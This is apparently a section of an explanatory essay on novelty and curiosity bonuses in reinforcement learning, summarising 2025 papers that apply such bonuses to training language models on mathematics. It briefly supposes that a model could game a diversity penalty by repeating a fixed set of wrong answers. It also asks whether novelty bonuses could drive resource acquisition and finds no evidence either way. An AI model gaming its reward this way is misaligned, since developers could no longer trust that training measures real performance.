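### A bonus the agent has to pay back

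A bonus can also guide an agent during training without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a potential Φ, which could be higher for less familiar states, and adds to each step from state s to state s′ the reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the discounted sum of these rewards, the potential the robot gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. If the potentials are bounded and the run never ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the bonus can't make one better than another.

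In the endless corridor, suppose home has a potential of 0.1 and each new cell a potential of 1, with γ = 0.99. The robot's first step out earns 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. Each further step into a new cell earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the discounted total of those later steps is −0.99, so walking forever is worth −0.1. Staying at home earns −0.001 per step, which also gives a discounted total of −0.1.

An ordinary count bonus of any size would make the robot walk forever here. With the potential, it has no reason to prefer walking to resting, so even a tiny penalty for moving would keep it at home. Early in training, the bonus can still encourage exploration, because the robot receives the 0.89 immediately and hasn't yet learned that it will be subtracted later.

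Keramati and Gutkin's reward for bodily needs has almost the same form, with the negative of the drive as its potential. It lacks the factor γ, so their agents still prefer to stay near the set point.

The cancellation depends on two conditions. When the robot leaves a cell, it must lose exactly the potential it gained on entering, even if the software has updated the visit count in between. The designer must also give every final state a potential of zero. Otherwise, a robot that jumps into an unfamiliar pit gains 0.89 and keeps it, because the run ends before that amount is subtracted.

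### What a frozen policy can keep

When training ends, developers often freeze the agent's weights, the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts. After that, a bonus can't change the policy, and the software may not compute one. The agent can still explore, because a policy doesn't need a reward to run.

If a robot always takes the same action in a given cell, then on a floor of 25 cells it must revisit some cell within 25 steps. From there it repeats its earlier actions, so it follows the same loop forever. A frozen policy without memory or randomness therefore can't keep exploring a finite world for long. In an endless corridor, however, the rule "go forward" keeps the robot entering new cells without any bonus.

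Memory makes a frozen policy much more flexible. Suppose the robot learned to go to the least visited cell, and its software keeps counting visits after training. If someone puts the robot in a new building with all counts at zero, it will search that building too. A network that carries information from one step to the next could learn a similar rule without explicit counts, and a language model could do so using the text of the conversation so far.

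How much of this habit survives probably depends on the last part of training. If a lifetime bonus has faded and exploring reduces task reward, further training should weaken the habit. An episodic bonus still rewards searching each new episode at the last update, so the frozen policy is more likely to keep searching. Batch rescaling could have the same effect on a lifetime bonus.

There is some evidence that curiosity has a lasting effect on an agent's weights. Burda and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained only on intrinsic reward learned a new task in a new environment much faster than they otherwise would have. But the agents may have kept useful skills or ways of processing images rather than a habit of exploring, so we can't infer from this what a frozen agent would do by itself.

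### Novelty bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The task reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and gives response i the advantage

(rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group)

For any one question, this task reward is satiable. Once every response is correct, the model has nothing more to gain.

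This kind of training makes a single response more likely to be correct but also makes the responses more alike. Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. When k is large, a model can do worse after training than before. In 2025 several research groups tried to fix this with novelty bonuses, which differ in what counts as familiar.

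#### Counting final answers

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) count how often the model has given each final answer to each question. Different lines of reasoning that end in the same answer count as the same. Even after a lot of sampling, the models had given fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so counting them is practical. The bonus is 1/√N, capped at 1, where N is the answer's count, and it fades over the whole of training. To stop the model from collecting the bonus by attaching an odd answer to familiar reasoning, the researchers train only the reasoning before the answer.

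The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus lasts too long. A wrong answer to a mathematics question will always be wrong, so the model has no reason to try it again, but the fourth attempt at the same answer still earns half the original bonus.

Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive until an answer's fourth appearance and negative after that. For the easier of their two datasets, they set the constant to 1, so even a new answer gets no bonus and each repetition is penalized.

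This caused a problem when all the responses to a question were correct. Their advantages are then all zero, so the novelty term alone determines the update. After early training, the correct answer is familiar and the term is negative, so the update would push the model away from an answer it gets right every time. This is a small-scale case of the treadmill hypothesis, because the model already earns the full task reward but is penalized for staying with what is familiar. Song and colleagues prevented this by setting the bonus to zero whenever all responses in the group are correct.

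They also measured how many different answers a model gave in eight attempts. On questions it had solved at some point in training, the average was 2.27 with the bonus and 2.28 without. On unsolved questions, it was 4.86 with the bonus and 4.81 without. The bonus didn't make this model search noticeably more widely after it had found the answer. The zero-bonus rule may be part of the reason.

The bonus produced modest, uneven gains on tests. At the best point in training on the harder dataset, averaged over three runs, it raised a Qwen model's pass@1 from 40.3 to 41.9 per cent and its pass@32 from 62.7 to 64.2 per cent. It raised a Llama model's pass@1 from 21.8 to 24.3 per cent but lowered its pass@32 from 47.4 to 44.8 per cent.

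Another version penalises a response for giving the same answer as others in the current batch and ignores earlier batches, so the penalty never fades. It raised the number of different answers to unsolved questions to 5.39 out of eight, and at the end of training it gave better pass@32 results than the lifetime count in all four combinations of model and dataset. Song and colleagues note that a model could avoid the penalty by repeating the same set of eight different wrong answers every time. Such a model would resemble the robot that circles its 25 cells.

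#### Comparing hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure novelty with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. They average these over a response to get a feature list h, and the bonus is

hᵀΣ⁻¹h

where Σ plays the same role as Λ in the feature-based bonus from the mathematical section. It records the responses in the current group of eight, and the software builds it afresh for every batch. A response that the model has given a thousand times before can therefore earn the full bonus again, provided it differs from the other seven. This bonus doesn't fade as training goes on, so the limits on the total bonus from a fixed number of features apply only within a group.

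On AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics competition, the model trained with this bonus did as well with 80 responses per question as an ordinary GRPO model with 256. Tuyls and colleagues used pass@1 on the same 30 questions to choose which version of each model to test, so the exact figures may be a little optimistic. They also found that the bonus-trained model's responses were less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than reinforce responses the model already tended to produce.

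They gave the bonus a weight of only 0.01 and dropped it when every response in the group was wrong, because using it there hurt performance. The bonus still applies when every response is correct. Suppose four of eight correct responses have a bonus of 0.4 and the other four have 0.6. Their total rewards are 1.004 and 1.006, which the standard GRPO formula turns into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for a group with four wrong responses, four correct ones, and no bonus. So with this formula, the bonus has as much influence on a fully solved question as correctness has on a half-solved one, however small its weight.

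#### Surprise and disagreement

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried to count whole responses by grouping those with similar meanings. Most responses fell into the same few groups, so the counts were of little use for measuring novelty. The researchers then used two signals from the model itself instead.

One bonus rewards responses that are improbable under the current model. It is the average of −log(probability) over a response's tokens (words or pieces of words). If the typical token has a probability of 0.5, the bonus is about 0.69 before scaling, and at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The bonus fades when training makes a response more probable. But the software keeps no record of past responses, so the bonus returns if the response becomes improbable again.

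Dai and colleagues cap this bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward's size, so it can't turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a gain. They also compare ways of reducing its weight over time. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
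| Linear decline | 48.7 |
| Cosine-shaped decline | 49.7 |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The bonus helped only when it declined, and it helped most when it stayed strong early and then disappeared. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, because two of the four tests have only 30 questions each.

The researchers also tracked how random the model's word choices were. With a constant bonus weight, this randomness kept fluctuating until the end of training. The run in which the bonus was abruptly removed was identical until then and more stable afterwards. This is fairly direct evidence that a lasting bonus can keep a language model's behaviour from settling, and that removing the bonus lets it settle. It doesn't show that the unsettled model kept finding new things.

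Their other signal comes from the part of the training system that predicts how much reward a partly finished response will get. Dai and colleagues trained up to 16 of these predictors at once, each on a different random sample of responses, and used their disagreement as the bonus. On average, this disagreement fell steadily during training. It was also lower on the training questions than on questions from other sources, as we would expect if it measures familiarity. The average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6 with 16 predictors but hardly changed with two.

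| Method | What counts as familiar | Does the bonus fade during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer counts (Song and colleagues) | A final answer the model has often given to this question | Yes |
| Batch penalty (Song and colleagues) | The same final answer elsewhere in the batch | No |
| Hidden states (Tuyls and colleagues) | A response similar to others in its group | No |
| Improbability (Dai and colleagues) | A response the current model finds probable | Yes, but it can return |
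| Disagreement (Dai and colleagues) | A response on which the reward predictions agree | Yes |

#### Novelty after training, and deployed systems

Tuyls and colleagues also used their bonus on models with frozen weights. For each question, they generated thousands of responses and picked a few to check, each time choosing the one least like those already picked. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this roughly halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on most tests. The smallest models gained nothing or did worse. In a test with protein sequences, where a computer prediction replaced laboratory work, the average number of checks fell from 240 to about 7.

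In another experiment, they added the bonus to the model's scores for each possible next token, which steered it away from its own earlier responses as it wrote. The model solved fewer problems this way than with ordinary sampling when it had few attempts, but more when it had over about 500. In both experiments the record of earlier responses covered a single question, so the search for novelty ended with that question. But the second experiment shows that a model with frozen weights can still have a novelty bonus, because the software around it can apply one.

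In all these experiments the model answers a question and stops. It has nothing to store for later, so we can't tell from the results whether a novelty bonus would lead a language model to acquire resources. Song and colleagues expect exploration to matter more in tasks with many turns, but they haven't tested such tasks.

The three papers also don't link the behaviour of any deployed system to a novelty bonus. Their training experiments used openly available models with four to eight billion parameters and measured performance on mathematics problems. Making such a link would require knowing that the developer had used a bonus, whether it was still active at the end of training, and how an otherwise identical model behaved without it. Behaviour that looks curious isn't enough evidence, since an assistant that opens every file in a folder may have learned to do so because thorough searches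 earned more task reward.
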